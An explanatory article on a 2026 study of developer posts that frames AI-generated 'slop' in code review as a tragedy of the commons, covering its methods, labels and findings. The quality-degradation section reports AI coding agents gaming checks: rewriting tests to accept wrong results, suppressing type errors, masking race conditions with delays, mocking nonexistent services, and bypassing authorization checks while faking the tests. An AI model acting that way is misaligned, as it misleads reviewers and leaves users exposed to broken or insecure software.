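# AI slop in software development as a tragedy of the commons

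## AI slop, code review and the tragedy of the commons

"AI slop" is low-quality content that people make with artificial intelligence, usually in quantity. In software development, it includes code, bug reports and documentation. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) concludes from 1,154 posts on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News that the problem is a tragedy of the commons, in which people who submit generated work gain speed while the burden falls on those who must check it, maintain it or rely on it. This is the researchers' interpretation of the posts, and judging it requires some knowledge of how software projects accept work from strangers.

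### How a change enters a project

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Many open-source projects keep their code on the hosting site GitHub. To change a project there, a contributor first makes a personal copy, called a fork, which normally takes no permission from the people who run the original. The contributor edits the copy, tests the edits and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the project's code. GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* lists what reviewers can see: the contributor's description, the discussion beneath it, the results of automated tests, and the "diff", a display of the changed lines. Reviewers read the diff, ask questions and often ask for changes. Someone with authority over the project then either merges the request or closes it.

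Maintainers have that authority. They may or may not have written the software, and many are volunteers. Automated tests save them some work by catching code that fails to run, but they can't show whether the change is wanted or whether anyone will be able to maintain it in three years. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, warns that "every contribution, no matter how simple or helpful, requires someone else's review", and that many projects have more incoming requests than people to deal with them. Some contributors never get an answer. Maintainers also have to read each bug report and find out whether the bug exists. Companies use pull requests too, with colleagues as reviewers, and the Reddit and Hacker News posts cover both settings.

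Review was scarce long before AI. Nadia Eghbal, who researches the economics of open source, described the shortage in Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (2019). She cited a 2015 study of popular GitHub projects, which found that nearly two-thirds had just one or two maintainers, and a 2016 study in which nearly half of all contributors had contributed exactly once and together made less than 2 percent of the changes. The game engine Godot claimed two core developers and received 9,471 issues (bug reports and requests) in 2018, about 182 a week. Eghbal attributed much of this to GitHub, which had made it easy for any developer to contribute to any project.

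Eghbal's 2020 book, *Working in Public*, took the argument further. *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022), a podcast interview about the book, discusses projects that resemble stadiums, with one or two developers and a huge crowd of users, hardly any of whom can help. The developers' attention is the scarce resource in these projects. The book calls a contribution "extractive" if the marginal cost of reviewing and merging it exceeds the marginal benefit to the people who produce the software. Many careful people have written extractive contributions by hand.

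The compiler project LLVM quotes that passage in its *AI Tool Use Policy*. According to the policy, maintainers before the arrival of language models would often review anything sent to them, because posting a change was a sign that its author might become a long-term contributor. The effort needed to write a patch unintentionally filtered submissions.

### What counts as AI slop

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of AI slop, listing three properties of typical examples. Superficial competence means that the content displays a skill that would take expertise without AI but has little substance. Asymmetric effort means that the maker did little or none of the work it would have required without AI. Mass producibility means that the maker can produce any amount of it for a mass audience. This last property needs some adjustment for software,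 because a pull request's audience may be a single maintainer, but one person can send similar requests to fifty projects in an afternoon.

A hypothetical example shows how the properties combine. A volunteer maintains a small library that converts dates between formats. A stranger who has never used it tells a coding agent (an AI program that can read and edit a project's files and run its tests) to find something to improve and submit the result. The agent splits a working function of twenty lines into nine short ones, puts a comment above each, and adds thirty tests for cases that the old tests already covered. Everything runs, and the library behaves as before, as the description states. The stranger gave the instruction in two minutes, but the maintainer needs an hour to read 400 lines and check that the behavior hasn't changed. Merging the request would make the code take longer to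 read without changing what the library does.

That pull request contains no hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement from an AI system. Slop can be free of hallucinations and still waste its recipients' time, as Baltes and colleagues point out. The request isn't spam either, because spam serves a commercial or criminal interest, and the stranger may sincerely believe that the library is now better. It differs from ordinary bad code mostly in effort. Bad code written by hand takes its author hours, which limits how much one person can send, and it tends to be clumsy enough that the reviewer notices early. Generated code is tidy and well commented, so the reviewer has to read closely to discover how little substance it has.

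Some contributors may want to improve their CVs rather than help the project. GitHub displays a developer's contributions on a public profile, and recruiters look at those profiles. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes the method from a maintainer's perspective. A contributor asks the AI model Claude for a list of interesting projects, asks it to find problems in them, and then asks it to open pull requests with the fixes. The contributor need not use the software or care about it. Neil suspects that a substantial amount of the new traffic comes from this method, but gives no count.

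Kommers and colleagues offer their three properties as a family resemblance, meaning that most slop shares them but they are not a strict test, and they concede that people still mostly know slop when they see it. Maintainers seem to judge it the same way. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop and found that maintainers gave no reason for most of them. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me". A slop label is therefore the recipient's judgement, and the recipient can be wrong about where the code came from or how good it is.

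Kommers and colleagues also defend slop, up to a point. They argue that people want more content than human beings can supply, that much of it is too specialised for anyone to make by hand, and that critics have dismissed popular forms before and later changed their minds. The argument works for a small program that somebody generates for private use and no reviewer has to read. It is weaker for pull requests. Viewers choose which videos to watch, but the maintainer of the date library did not ask for the nine functions, and somebody has to read them to know whether they are any good.

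### The pasture and the reviewer's hour

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from the title of an essay by a biologist, Hardin (1968), who describes a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. Once the pasture has as many animals as it can support, a herdsman who adds one more still keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin writes as a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons this way and adds animals, and together they ruin the pasture. The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd had already asked in 1832 why cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted", according to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

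Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and adding a cow brings its owner a gain of 1 but does 5 in damage, which all ten share equally. The owner bears only 0.5 of the damage, so he gains 0.5 overall. The other nine lose 4.5 between them, leaving the group 4 worse off. In general, with *n* herdsmen, a private gain *g* and a total damage *d* shared equally, a self-interested herdsman adds the cow whenever *g* is greater than his share of the damage, *d*/*n*. The group loses whenever *d* is greater than *g*, so his choice harms the group whenever *d* is between *g* and *n* times *g*.

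Economists call the 4.5 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, a follow-up paper by Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), puts contributors in the place of the herdsmen. The main shared resource, equivalent to the pasture, is "reviewer capacity", the time and expertise available for assessing contributions. A developer who submits generated code without checking it finishes sooner and has one more contribution to show. The extra work falls on the reviewer who has to catch the mistakes, or on the maintainer who traces a fault back to that code months later. The incentive is even more lopsided for the date library than on Hardin's pasture, because a stranger who does not use the library bears almost none of the damage.

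Hardin also applied the story to pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner releases untreated waste because the owner's share of the harm costs less than treating the waste. Submitting unchecked code resembles this quite closely. The stranger could have read the 400 lines before sending them, but left that to the maintainer because it was less work.

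In this comparison, the herdsmen deplete the reviewers' time. A million people can download the date library without using up the code, but an hour the maintainer spends reviewing the nine functions is no longer available for anyone else's pull request. Eghbal made this distinction in the 2020 book, in a passage that *Making is Show Business now* (2020) quotes. It blames "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention", rather than heavy use of the code, for making the work untenable. Linåker, Link and Lumbard (2024), in *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure*, likewise call maintainers' time and labour a "depletable resource". Both works predate the argument over slop, so the idea that strangers can overuse a maintainer's attention did not come from that argument.

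Hardin saw two solutions: private property, and coercion that the people affected have agreed to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had sustained fisheries, forests and other shared resources, largely through rules they set and enforced themselves.

### Coding agents in late 2026

The posts behind the study date from 2025, and the tools have advanced since then. GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes a record year in which developers built software with agents. More than 40 percent of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Those agent-drafted requests numbered 110 million in September, about six times the March figure. These numbers imply that the monthly total, from people and agents combined,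 at least doubled in half a year, from roughly 108 million to more than 220 million. There is therefore much more to review, though an agent's draft is not necessarily slop, and the figures do not show how many of the drafts their senders had checked.

The agents have also become more accurate. In October 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said that reports of invented security flaws had largely stopped, but that the project still received many correct AI-assisted reports, often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Stenberg does not call these slop, because the problems in them are real. Baltes and colleagues apply the word to the padding, which adds to the reading without helping anyone assess the flaw. Either way, somebody at curl has to read the report. The three researchers grant that better models may shorten each review. But as long as a person must check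 or approve some part of every contribution, total review time still grows with the number of contributions.

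## How the study was done and what it can show

On 26 and 27 September 2025, Baltes, Cheong and Treude searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" in three of Reddit's programming forums (r/programming, r/learnprogramming and r/ExperiencedDevs) and on Hacker News. They set no limit on the age of the posts. Hacker News has no separate forums by topic, so they added "software" to that search to keep the results relevant. They reviewed all the results and kept each discussion with at least one vote and one comment.

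This gave them 13 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News search results, or 16 documents in total. They dropped one Reddit thread because its participants discussed successful uses of AI and did not treat slop as a problem. The remaining 15 documents contain 1,154 posts. The earliest Reddit thread dates from January 2025, and the Hacker News comments the researchers cite date from April to September of that year.

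A Reddit thread that matched the search came with all its replies, including those from people who never used the phrase and may have disliked it. Hacker News search results are mostly individual comments containing the search words, without the surrounding conversation. Disagreement was therefore more likely to appear in the Reddit material.

The 1,154 posts are also weaker evidence than 1,154 independent opinions would be, because the corpus is closer to a dozen long conversations plus some separate comments. People in a thread answer one another, one angry opening post can set the subject for a hundred replies, and the same person may write ten of them.

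### From 40 labels to 15

Qualitative researchers sort text by attaching labels, called codes, to passages. The full list of codes is a codebook. Cheong started with open coding, reading five Reddit threads without a fixed list and adding a code whenever a new theme appeared. This produced 40 codes. All three researchers then compared the codes' meaning and scope and merged those that overlapped, a step called axial coding, which left eight. Baltes revised the codebook ten more times with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and expanded it to 15 codes. Baltes had the final say over changes to the codebook's structure, and the other two researchers approved the result.

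Fourteen of the fifteen labels name topics, and the other marks sarcasm. A post can have several labels. If the maintainer of the date library had written "Lost my evening to a 400-line PR and the guy couldn't tell me what it did" on Reddit, the post would get one label for the burden on reviewers and another for contributors who don't understand their own submissions.

The five threads that Cheong read first probably influenced the codebook more than the other ten documents did, because they supplied the original 40 labels. The ten revisions allowed themes from other documents to be added, but the first draft used nothing from Hacker News.

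### Claude's labels and Cheong's corrections

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, labelled the whole corpus in two passes, first picking out the relevant parts of each discussion and then attaching the labels. Baltes reviewed the output of both passes. Cheong then checked every label in all 15 documents over four rounds and changed 234 labels. The final data contain 1,603 labels on 978 posts, and the other 176 posts have no label. If the total number of labels was similar before the check, Cheong changed about one in seven.

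This is more checking than usual, since researchers who use language models for such work commonly check only a sample. Baltes, Cheong and Treude had reason to be careful, as they cite a warning, co-written by Treude, that claims about automating qualitative analysis generalise too far from narrow successes.

The procedure still has two weaknesses. Cheong was correcting existing labels, and people tend to leave a plausible label in place even when they would have chosen a different one themselves. Checking existing labels is also better at finding wrong labels than missing ones. If Claude wrongly discarded a post as irrelevant in its first pass, the post had no label to check.

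The researchers report no measure of agreement between labellers. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, which compares two people who labelled the same posts independently. If *p* is the share of posts on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). For example, if two people each give a rare label to 10 of 100 posts and agree on 90 of the 100, kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, because they would agree on about 82 by chance.

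No two people labelled the posts independently, so the study can't report a kappa, a measure of agreement, between two people. Many qualitative researchers would not object, because they regard labelling as interpretation that a team should settle by discussion. But without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether another team using the same codebook would have labelled the posts the same way.

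This description of Cheong's check comes from the revised version of the study. The March 2026 preprint described the check differently, but the results seem to have stayed the same. The Decoder's April news article, *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"*, gives 256, 227 and 226 posts for the three most frequent labels, and the revised version gives the same figures. Labelling errors would distort counts like these the most. The argument about a commons depends much less on the counts, because it concerns how the themes fit together.

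### Links drawn by hand

The study presents the 14 topical labels in three clusters: Review Friction, Quality Degradation, and Forces and Consequences. To form the clusters, the researchers first built a network by linking each pair of labels they considered related. A link could mean that one theme causes the other, that the two overlap, or that the researchers had needed to define the boundary between them. They then ran the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding groups in networks.

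The Louvain method looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, a measure of how far links fall inside groups rather than between them. For each group, it takes the share of all links that lie inside the group and subtracts the share that would lie there if the links were rewired at random:

*Q* = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *L* is the number inside a given group, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to that group's points. The sum runs over all groups. The algorithm starts with every point in its own group and moves points into neighbouring groups as long as *Q* rises. Then it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

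For example, six labels might form two triangles joined by one link, making seven links in total. Each triangle contains three of the links, or 0.43 of the total. It also has half of all the link ends, so random wiring would put 0.25 of the links inside it. With each triangle as a group, *Q* is 2 × (0.43 − 0.25), or about 0.36. Putting all six labels into one group gives a *Q* of zero, so the algorithm selects the two triangles.

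The calculation is exact, but it starts from the researchers' opinion of which labels belong together, so different links could have produced different clusters from the same posts. The causal links need particular caution because the algorithm can't confirm them. A link between bad incentives and overworked reviewers, for example, would show only that the researchers believe the incentives contribute to the overwork. The posts provide a partial check, since the researchers report that the pairs of labels that tended to occur together on the same post were consistent with the clusters.

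### Who is missing from the corpus

"AI slop" is an insult, so a search for the term mostly finds people who are willing to use it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude acknowledge this bias. Their search missed neutral and favourable accounts of AI coding, as well as critics who used other words. A maintainer who complained about "bot spam" would be in the corpus only if someone in the same thread had written "AI slop".

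The Decoder likewise describes the study as a map of a critical subgroup's arguments. It adds that proponents of AI would probably argue that as the technology improves, it matters less whether people find the code good, provided that it works and AI agents can maintain it. The article cites an OpenAI employee who expects manual review of generated code to end soon, and who concedes that some of the resulting failures will be unusually hard to debug but does not expect them to last. If manual review does end, reviewers' time will no longer be the scarce resource. The study can't show how many developers expect this, because the researchers collected its corpus by searching for "ai slop".

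The bias affects the two halves of the commons argument differently. The argument is that people who submit generated code benefit while others bear the burden. The posts are good evidence of the burden, since reviewers are describing their own work. The evidence of the benefit is mostly second-hand, because it comes from annoyed colleagues saying what they think someone else gained. A contributor who had saved three hours with an agent had little reason to join a thread about slop. The researchers also dropped the thread on successful AI use, which was sensible for a study of complaints but may have removed accounts of such benefits.

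The researchers do not claim that their frequencies hold for developers in general. The most common label, for incentives and other structural causes of slop, is on 26 percent of the labelled posts. The share of developers who blame incentives could differ, because it is unclear how many people wrote those posts, and people who comment in such threads differ from people who don't. The study can establish that a complaint exists and how developers express it, but measuring how common it is would require a survey of a known population.

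The researchers point out that public posts have an advantage over interviews and surveys. People in an interview may misremember events or give the answer that makes them look good, whereas the posters were writing to other developers, with no researcher asking questions. But some of the posts describe things that happened long before, so memory still plays a part. Forums also have their own pressures, since a funny complaint will often get more votes than a dull, accurate one, and sarcasm was the fourth most common label. The researchers also couldn't ask follow-up questions, such as how long reviews take when a poster reports that six reviewers receive 30 pull requests a day, or how many of those requests involved AI.

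All of the posts were more than a year old by December 2026. The researchers accept that particular faults of the tools may have disappeared since then. This has already happened at curl, where reports of invented security flaws have given way to long, repetitive reports of real ones. The researchers also suggest that the structural dynamics may persist, but posts from 2025 can't confirm that prediction.

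### Where the commons comes from

None of the 15 labels is "commons". The researchers raise the idea in the introduction and return to it in the discussion, where they write that their findings "support framing AI slop as a tragedy of the commons". None of the posts they quote in the results contains the word "commons". The whole corpus is public, in the research archive Zenodo and on a website that displays every labelled post, so anyone can search the other posts for the word.

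One developer compares AI to offshoring, in which a company gets a task done more cheaply and then spends more on supervision and repairs. Another says that people who want a greener activity chart on GitHub "shouldn't steal open source maintainers' time". The offshoring comparison implies that a company has miscalculated its own costs and that better accounting would help, while the comparison to stealing implies a culprit and a victim. Neither requires a shared resource that many people wear down together even though each of them is behaving reasonably, as Hardin's pasture does.

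Researchers may use a concept that the people they study never mention. Whether the interpretation holds depends on whether the posts contain evidence for each part of a tragedy of the commons, and they do for some parts. Reviewers describe burdens that other people have pushed onto them, and they describe their time as limited. The posts also contain evidence of individual gain, though most of it is secondhand. They provide the least evidence of ruin. A reviewer can report being exhausted, but a thread of such reports does not show whether a project's total capacity for review is shrinking, or whether the project has found more reviewers or started closing requests unread.

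One of the labels may also overstate how closely the posts match the theory. The codebook defines reviewer burden as one person saving time "while the reviewer bears the cost". That definition combines the observation that reviewing is hard work with half of the economic argument, that someone else benefits from that work. A post that complained only about the work might have received the same label.

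The posts about reviewing also come disproportionately from workplaces. The published codebook links to seven examples of reviewer burden, and five are from a single Reddit thread. People in that thread mention "someone on my team" and an organisation's written rule about who is responsible for a pull request. These seven are only a selection, and the full set may be more varied. Still, a reviewer at a company has a manager who could change the rules, unlike a volunteer who receives code from strangers, and the commons interpretation does not distinguish between the two situations.

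The researchers cite two outside studies for support. In a comparison by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, generated code had more high-risk security vulnerabilities than code written by people. In a survey by Liang, Yang and Myers, developers valued AI assistants for their speed but had trouble getting correct output from them. Both studies make the complaints about quality more believable, and the survey adds some direct evidence that users gain speed. But as the researchers describe them, neither measures how much work falls on reviewers. The researchers do not test the commons interpretation against a rival such as the offshoring comparison.

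### From preprint to publication

Press coverage somewhat blurred the distinction between the developers' complaints and the researchers' interpretation. In April 2026 The Decoder reported that "the critical developers describe AI slop as a tragedy of the commons". The article is careful about the bias in the sample, but this sentence attributes to the posters a conclusion that Baltes, Cheong and Treude drew.

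In a follow-up essay posted on 21 April, Baltes and colleagues present the commons claim more explicitly as their own, opening the abstract with "We argue". They also revised the study and changed its title. *IEEE Software*, a magazine for software professionals and researchers, has since published the study online ahead of print, and *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, has accepted the essay. The essay uses Ostrom's work to develop proposals for managing the commons. It does not add a second body of evidence that the commons exists, so the claim rests on the same set of posts in both magazines.

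## What the developers said

In the posts that Baltes and colleagues labelled, the most common subject was why people produce slop, followed by faults in the AI tools and then countermeasures. These three subjects account for 44 percent of the 1,603 labels, and each post has 1.6 labels on average.

The table shows all 15 labels. Sarcasm ranks fourth with 155 posts, and the two least common labels have 29 each. The counts for the nine labels in between add up to 681, an average of about 76.

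| Cluster | Label | What it marks | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Friction | Slop mitigations | Ways to prevent, contain or respond to slop | 226 |
| | AI content detection | Spotting or proving that something is AI-generated | 29–155 |
| | Reviewer burden | Extra work for the people who check submissions | 29–155 |
| | Developer accountability | The principle that developers answer for whatever they submit | 29–155 |
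| | Trust erosion in collaboration | Loss of trust in shared work because of AI content | 29 |
| Quality Degradation | AI limitations | Poor output that comes from the tool, however skilled the user | 227 |
| | Codebase degradation | Damage to a project's own code | 29–155 |
| | Knowledge-ecosystem degradation | Damage to documentation, tutorials and question-and-answer sites | 29–155 |
| | Producer comprehension gap | Authors who can't evaluate what they submit | 29–155 |
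| | Skill atrophy | Developers losing ability as they rely on AI | 29 |
| Forces and Consequences | Structural drivers | Incentives, corporate interests and cost-cutting | 256 |
| | Mandated AI adoption | AI tools or features that developers can't refuse | 29–155 |
| | Craft erosion | Grief or disillusionment about what the work has become | 29–155 |
| | Workforce disruption | Effects on jobs, hiring and careers | 29–155 |
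| Rhetorical | Sarcastic skepticism | Irony and mock enthusiasm | 155 |

The ranking suggests that these critics blame incentives and tools more than individual contributors. Two labels, producer comprehension gap and developer accountability, put the responsibility on individuals. Each can be on at most 155 posts, so they total at most 310, compared with 483 for structural drivers and AI limitations. Part of the gap comes from how broadly the researchers defined structural drivers. That label covers everything from bounty payments to corporate cost-cutting, so it will fit more posts than one about contributors who don't understand their code.

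Sarcasm occurred most often in posts that also discussed structural drivers or AI limitations. Mitigations came up almost exactly as often as AI limitations but coincided with sarcasm less, so the overlap between sarcasm and AI limitations wasn't only due to how common the topic was. The developers seem to have joked mostly about companies and tools, and been more serious about what to do. Baltes and colleagues think the humour helped people cope. One poster wrote of "the joy of spending your limited free time" on bug reports that the submitters hadn't bothered to write themselves.

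The ranking supports the commons argument less clearly. The researchers call the imbalance between generating code and reviewing it a dominant theme, yet the reviewer burden label also ranks below sarcasm, so it applies to fewer than one in six labelled posts. The burden could still be large, because people who complain about incentives may take the extra work for granted.

### Review friction

The team with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers has five requests a day for each reviewer, if each request needs only one. If each review took an hour, the time the maintainer of the date library spent on the nine functions, each person would review for five hours a day, or ten if the team required two approvals.

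Some of the anger was about the kind of work rather than the amount. A reviewer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Reviewers normally assume that the author has read the code, considered alternatives and can explain the result. If none of this is true, the reviewer has nobody to ask about the code.

Another poster said that contributors were "literally just using you to do their job". The reviewer works out what is wrong with the code, and the contributor gives the criticism to the AI tool as its next prompt. The reviewer then has to read the new version carefully, while the contributor only has to copy a comment. It would take fewer steps for the reviewer to prompt the tool directly.

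A third reviewer reported that development had become faster but the team now spent more time on review, and concluded, "Doesn't look like any benefit." This is a milder claim than a tragedy of the commons, in which the group ends up worse off.

Reviewers also tried to recognise generated code early. They looked for emojis in code comments, and one wrote that "if the comment has an emoji it's a guarantee". Other signs were comments explaining every step, a wordy style and odd special characters. Some reviewers relied on intuition, including one who needed only five minutes to recognise generated code in a teammate's pull request of one or two thousand lines.

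None of these signs shows whether the code works. A contributor can remove most of them by telling the tool to leave out emojis and write fewer comments, and some people write wordy comments by hand. The posts the researchers quote don't describe anyone checking whether a guess was correct, so it is hard to know how often the confident reviewers were right. One developer admitted finding a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

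The researchers count this kind of suspicion as part of trust erosion, a label they applied to only 29 posts. The five examples linked in the codebook come from five different threads, so the complaint was rare but not confined to one conversation. The label also covers distrust of a tool, which is different from doubting a colleague who used to be reliable. A reviewer of a pull request from an AI agent wrote, "I don't know how you could trust any of it."

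Many developers said that whoever submits code is responsible for it, however they produced it: "It's not AI's code, it's my code." Under one organisation's written rules, developers own their pull requests, may never shift the responsibility to AI, and know that the quality of those requests counts in their yearly performance review.

Baltes and colleagues report that posters widely endorsed the norm, but all four examples of it linked in the codebook come from the same workplace discussion that supplied most of the examples of reviewer burden. An employer can enforce such a norm through pay and promotion, but the date library's maintainer has no such power over strangers who send code, and they can move on to another project if the maintainer complains.

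Other measures limited what reviewers had to accept. Some reviewers refused pull requests of 500 lines or more, although that limit would still allow the 400-line request to the date library. Others required authors to review their own code before anyone else did. One team arranged a second review by an outside team, which may catch more mistakes but takes more reviewer time.

Asking the author to explain the code in a live conversation tests more directly whether they have read it. Somebody who left everything to an agent will have trouble saying why the function now has nine parts. The conversation takes the reviewer's time, but it also takes the author's, so sending unread code no longer requires almost no effort.

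### Quality degradation

Many of the technical complaints describe AI tools that hide the sign of a problem without fixing it. One example is silencing type errors, the warnings some programming languages give when developers confuse types of value, such as numbers and text. If a shop's website reads the quantity in an order as the text "12" and then adds one, the result in JavaScript, the language of most web pages, is "121", because adding to text attaches another character.

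A type checker warns when text appears where the program expects a number. Posters complained that AI tools removed such warnings by declaring the value as type "any", which makes the checker accept any value. This leaves the error in place, so the customer still receives 121 items.

AI tools also hid timing faults. A page might try to show a customer's address before the server has sent it. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. A proper repair makes the page wait for the address. Baltes and colleagues describe how a model might instead add a fixed delay with JavaScript's setTimeout function. If the delay is half a second, the page works in testing, where the server responds quickly, but fails when the server takes a full second. Other posters saw tools delete faulty code instead of fixing it.

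Rewritten tests cause more trouble, because reviewers rely on tests to decide what they don't need to check by hand. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. If the delivery charge should be 5 euros and the program calculates 50, the test fails. Posters described agents that changed the test to accept the wrong result, which in this example would mean changing the expected answer to 50. All the tests then pass, and the reviewer has to read them as well as the program to find out why.

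One agent "hallucinated external services, then mocked out the hallucinated external services". An external service is a system that a program contacts over the network, such as a bank's payment system. Developers often test with a mock, an imitation that returns prepared answers, so that testing a checkout page doesn't charge a real card. This agent's mocks imitated services that didn't exist, so the code was consistent with itself, but outside the tests the program would have had nothing to contact.

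The most alarming example involved authorization, the checks that decide what each user is allowed to see and do. In one pull request, an AI tool had made the program exit its checking routine early, which skipped most of the checks. In the tests, the tool had also replaced many of the checks with imitations, and the tests passed. On a hospital's website, a fault like this could let any logged-in patient open other patients' records.

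Posters also described "death loops", in which an agent produced one confident but wrong fix after another. One developer blamed the training data, arguing that almost all existing code is mediocre or worse and that language models learn to reproduce it "without understanding". That would explain clumsy code fairly well. It is a less convincing explanation for the rewritten tests, since an ordinary programmer knows that changing the result a test expects doesn't fix the program.

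Developers worried that merging such code creates technical debt, the future work that results from a shortcut. One said that with AI "you accrue technical debt at a much higher speed too". The fixed delay is an example, because someone will eventually have to find it, work out what problem it was hiding and write the proper repair. A Hacker News commenter who described themselves as pro-AI and used AI assistants for coding still feared "severe degradation of software quality across the board".

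Skilled developers can catch some of these faults before they submit their code. Others couldn't notice them. One reviewer asked the contributors behind a pull request whether they knew what their code did. They didn't, and the request failed review. A designer used AI to build an entire web application, and the code was such a mess that a freelancer hired to repair it removed more than 90 of its 100 files.

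Some developers complained about public knowledge, the material they learn from. One poster had begun to find tutorials and documentation that left out essential steps or used "a class that doesn't exist" (a class is a named building block of a program). AI tools do invent classes, but an old tutorial can have the same fault if the software's makers have since removed the class.

A poster in the same thread offered an explanation that has little to do with AI. Software companies employ developer relations staff, who help outside programmers use their products and often maintain the documentation and sample code. According to this poster, the field was "absolutely gutted in the layoffs starting in 2022". Slop probably didn't cause layoffs that early, and documentation goes out of date when nobody maintains it. All four linked examples for this label come from that thread, so the evidence that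 slop has damaged public knowledge is thin.

The skill atrophy label covers two worries. One is that experienced developers will forget what they know. A Reddit user accused colleagues of letting AI do their jobs while they "slowly let their brains rot away". The other is that beginners will never learn. A Hacker News commenter called this a Catch-22 because using AI well takes experience, but engineers gain experience by doing the work that AI now does for them. The commenter wondered where new experienced engineers would come from.

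Only 29 posts received the skill label, a small number for such a familiar fear. The developers were complaining about other people's code, so they may not have been thinking much about their own abilities.

### Forces and consequences

Posters thought several kinds of reward encourage slop. GitHub's contribution graph turns greener as a developer does more. Bug bounties pay outsiders who report security flaws. Search engines send readers to pages that rank well, whoever wrote them. One commenter predicted that generated contributions would "be weaponised by people trying to boost their profile" in a shrinking job market.

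Baltes and colleagues see these as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to push it up. A busy contribution graph used to be a sign that someone had worked hard, because filling it took effort. When an agent can fill it in an afternoon, a recruiter learns much less from it.

A bounty can have this problem even though it pays only for real flaws. Suppose the reward is 500 dollars and a generated report has a 1 percent chance of being right. The report is then worth 5 dollars on average to its sender, who may have spent two minutes on it. The project has to read about a hundred reports for each one it pays for, which takes 50 hours if each report takes half an hour to investigate.

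Baltes and colleagues point out that Hardin's pasture had no incentive systems like bounties and contribution graphs. These are meant, at least nominally, to encourage work that benefits everyone. In Hardin's terms, they raise the private gain from a submission, so people send code or reports even when they have no use for the software.

Some of the pressure comes from inside companies. One developer said that vendors sell AI as a way to develop software faster, which adds "an extra subconscious incentive" to rush work into production to achieve the promised speed. This can happen without bonuses or targets. The developer who compared AI to offshoring posted in the same thread.

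In other cases, managers directly ordered developers to use AI tools. The study's title comes from a post about a company's "huge push for teams to adopt tools like Cursor", an AI code editor. The poster accepted that such tools can generate code but said the result was becoming "an endless stream of AI slop". The phrase described the effect of an employer's policy on its own staff, although it would apply equally well to the flood of requests that open-source projects receive from strangers.

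At another company, senior executives ran parts of the code through AI tools and pasted the output "as an answer to every technical problem". Developers need more tact to reject a boss's contribution than a stranger's pull request. The researchers also note that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly objected to the term "slop", while developers in the corpus complained about output from Microsoft's tools.

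Other posters were sad to lose the work itself. One asked what they gained by saving an hour or two of writing code, which they enjoyed, if they then spent the same time "deshittifying it, which I don't like at all". A company that measures only hours would see no difference, but the developer is worse off because cleanup has replaced the part of the job they liked.

The effects on hiring included fraud. One poster listed "fake LinkedIn profiles, fake GitHub, fake resumes", and said that their company had interviewed and made an offer to an applicant who turned out not to exist. Another developer had disguised their LinkedIn profile because fraudsters were copying its employment history, which made the profile less useful for showing to employers.

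Some developers expected to profit from slop. One planned to keep their skills sharp because there would be "a huge demand for people who can clean up the mess", and was happy to help "for a good price". The freelancer who deleted 90 files had already found such work. If that prediction is right, slop could make experienced programmers more valuable, at least while there are still enough of them.

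### The complaints and the five shared resources

In their follow-up essay, Baltes and colleagues name five shared resources that slop wears down: reviewer capacity, the integrity of codebases, public knowledge, trust between collaborators, and the supply of future experts, which they call the talent pipeline. A complaint fits this scheme if one person gains by damaging something others also depend on, and several of the complaints fit it to different degrees.

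The posts about reviewing fit the tragedy of the commons best. A contributor who forwards a reviewer's criticism to an AI tool finishes a task, while the reviewer loses an hour that could have gone to someone else's code. The posters say a lot about the lost time but almost nothing about the other contributors waiting for a review. That omission matters to the argument because the lost time harms those contributors only if they wait longer or get a worse review.

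Damage to code fits the tragedy of the commons when many people work on the code or use it. The developer whose code skipped authorization checks would have closed a ticket, while every user of the software would have carried the risk. The designer's application is different because, as the poster tells it, the people who had the app hired the freelancer themselves, so they bore the cost of the bad code. They made a poor bargain, but they didn't use up anything that belonged to others.

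A bad tutorial takes little effort to publish and wastes the time of everyone who follows it, so public knowledge also fits the tragedy of the commons, in the same way that pollution does. The researchers add a longer-term danger based on model collapse, in which language models deteriorate when they are trained on the output of earlier models. The essay raises the possibility of a human version, in which programmers learn from faulty generated examples and then write more of them. The complaints in the posts, about missing steps and nonexistent classes, fall far short of that outcome.

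According to the essay, trust is what makes contributions worth reviewing. A maintainer who has received ten worthless pull requests in a row will be less patient with the eleventh, even if a careful beginner wrote it by hand. None of the quoted posts comes from such a beginner. The clearest innocent victim in them is the developer who disguised a LinkedIn profile, but the researchers classified that complaint as workforce disruption. The complaint also involves deliberate fraud, whereas Hardin's herdsmen were only looking after their own interests.

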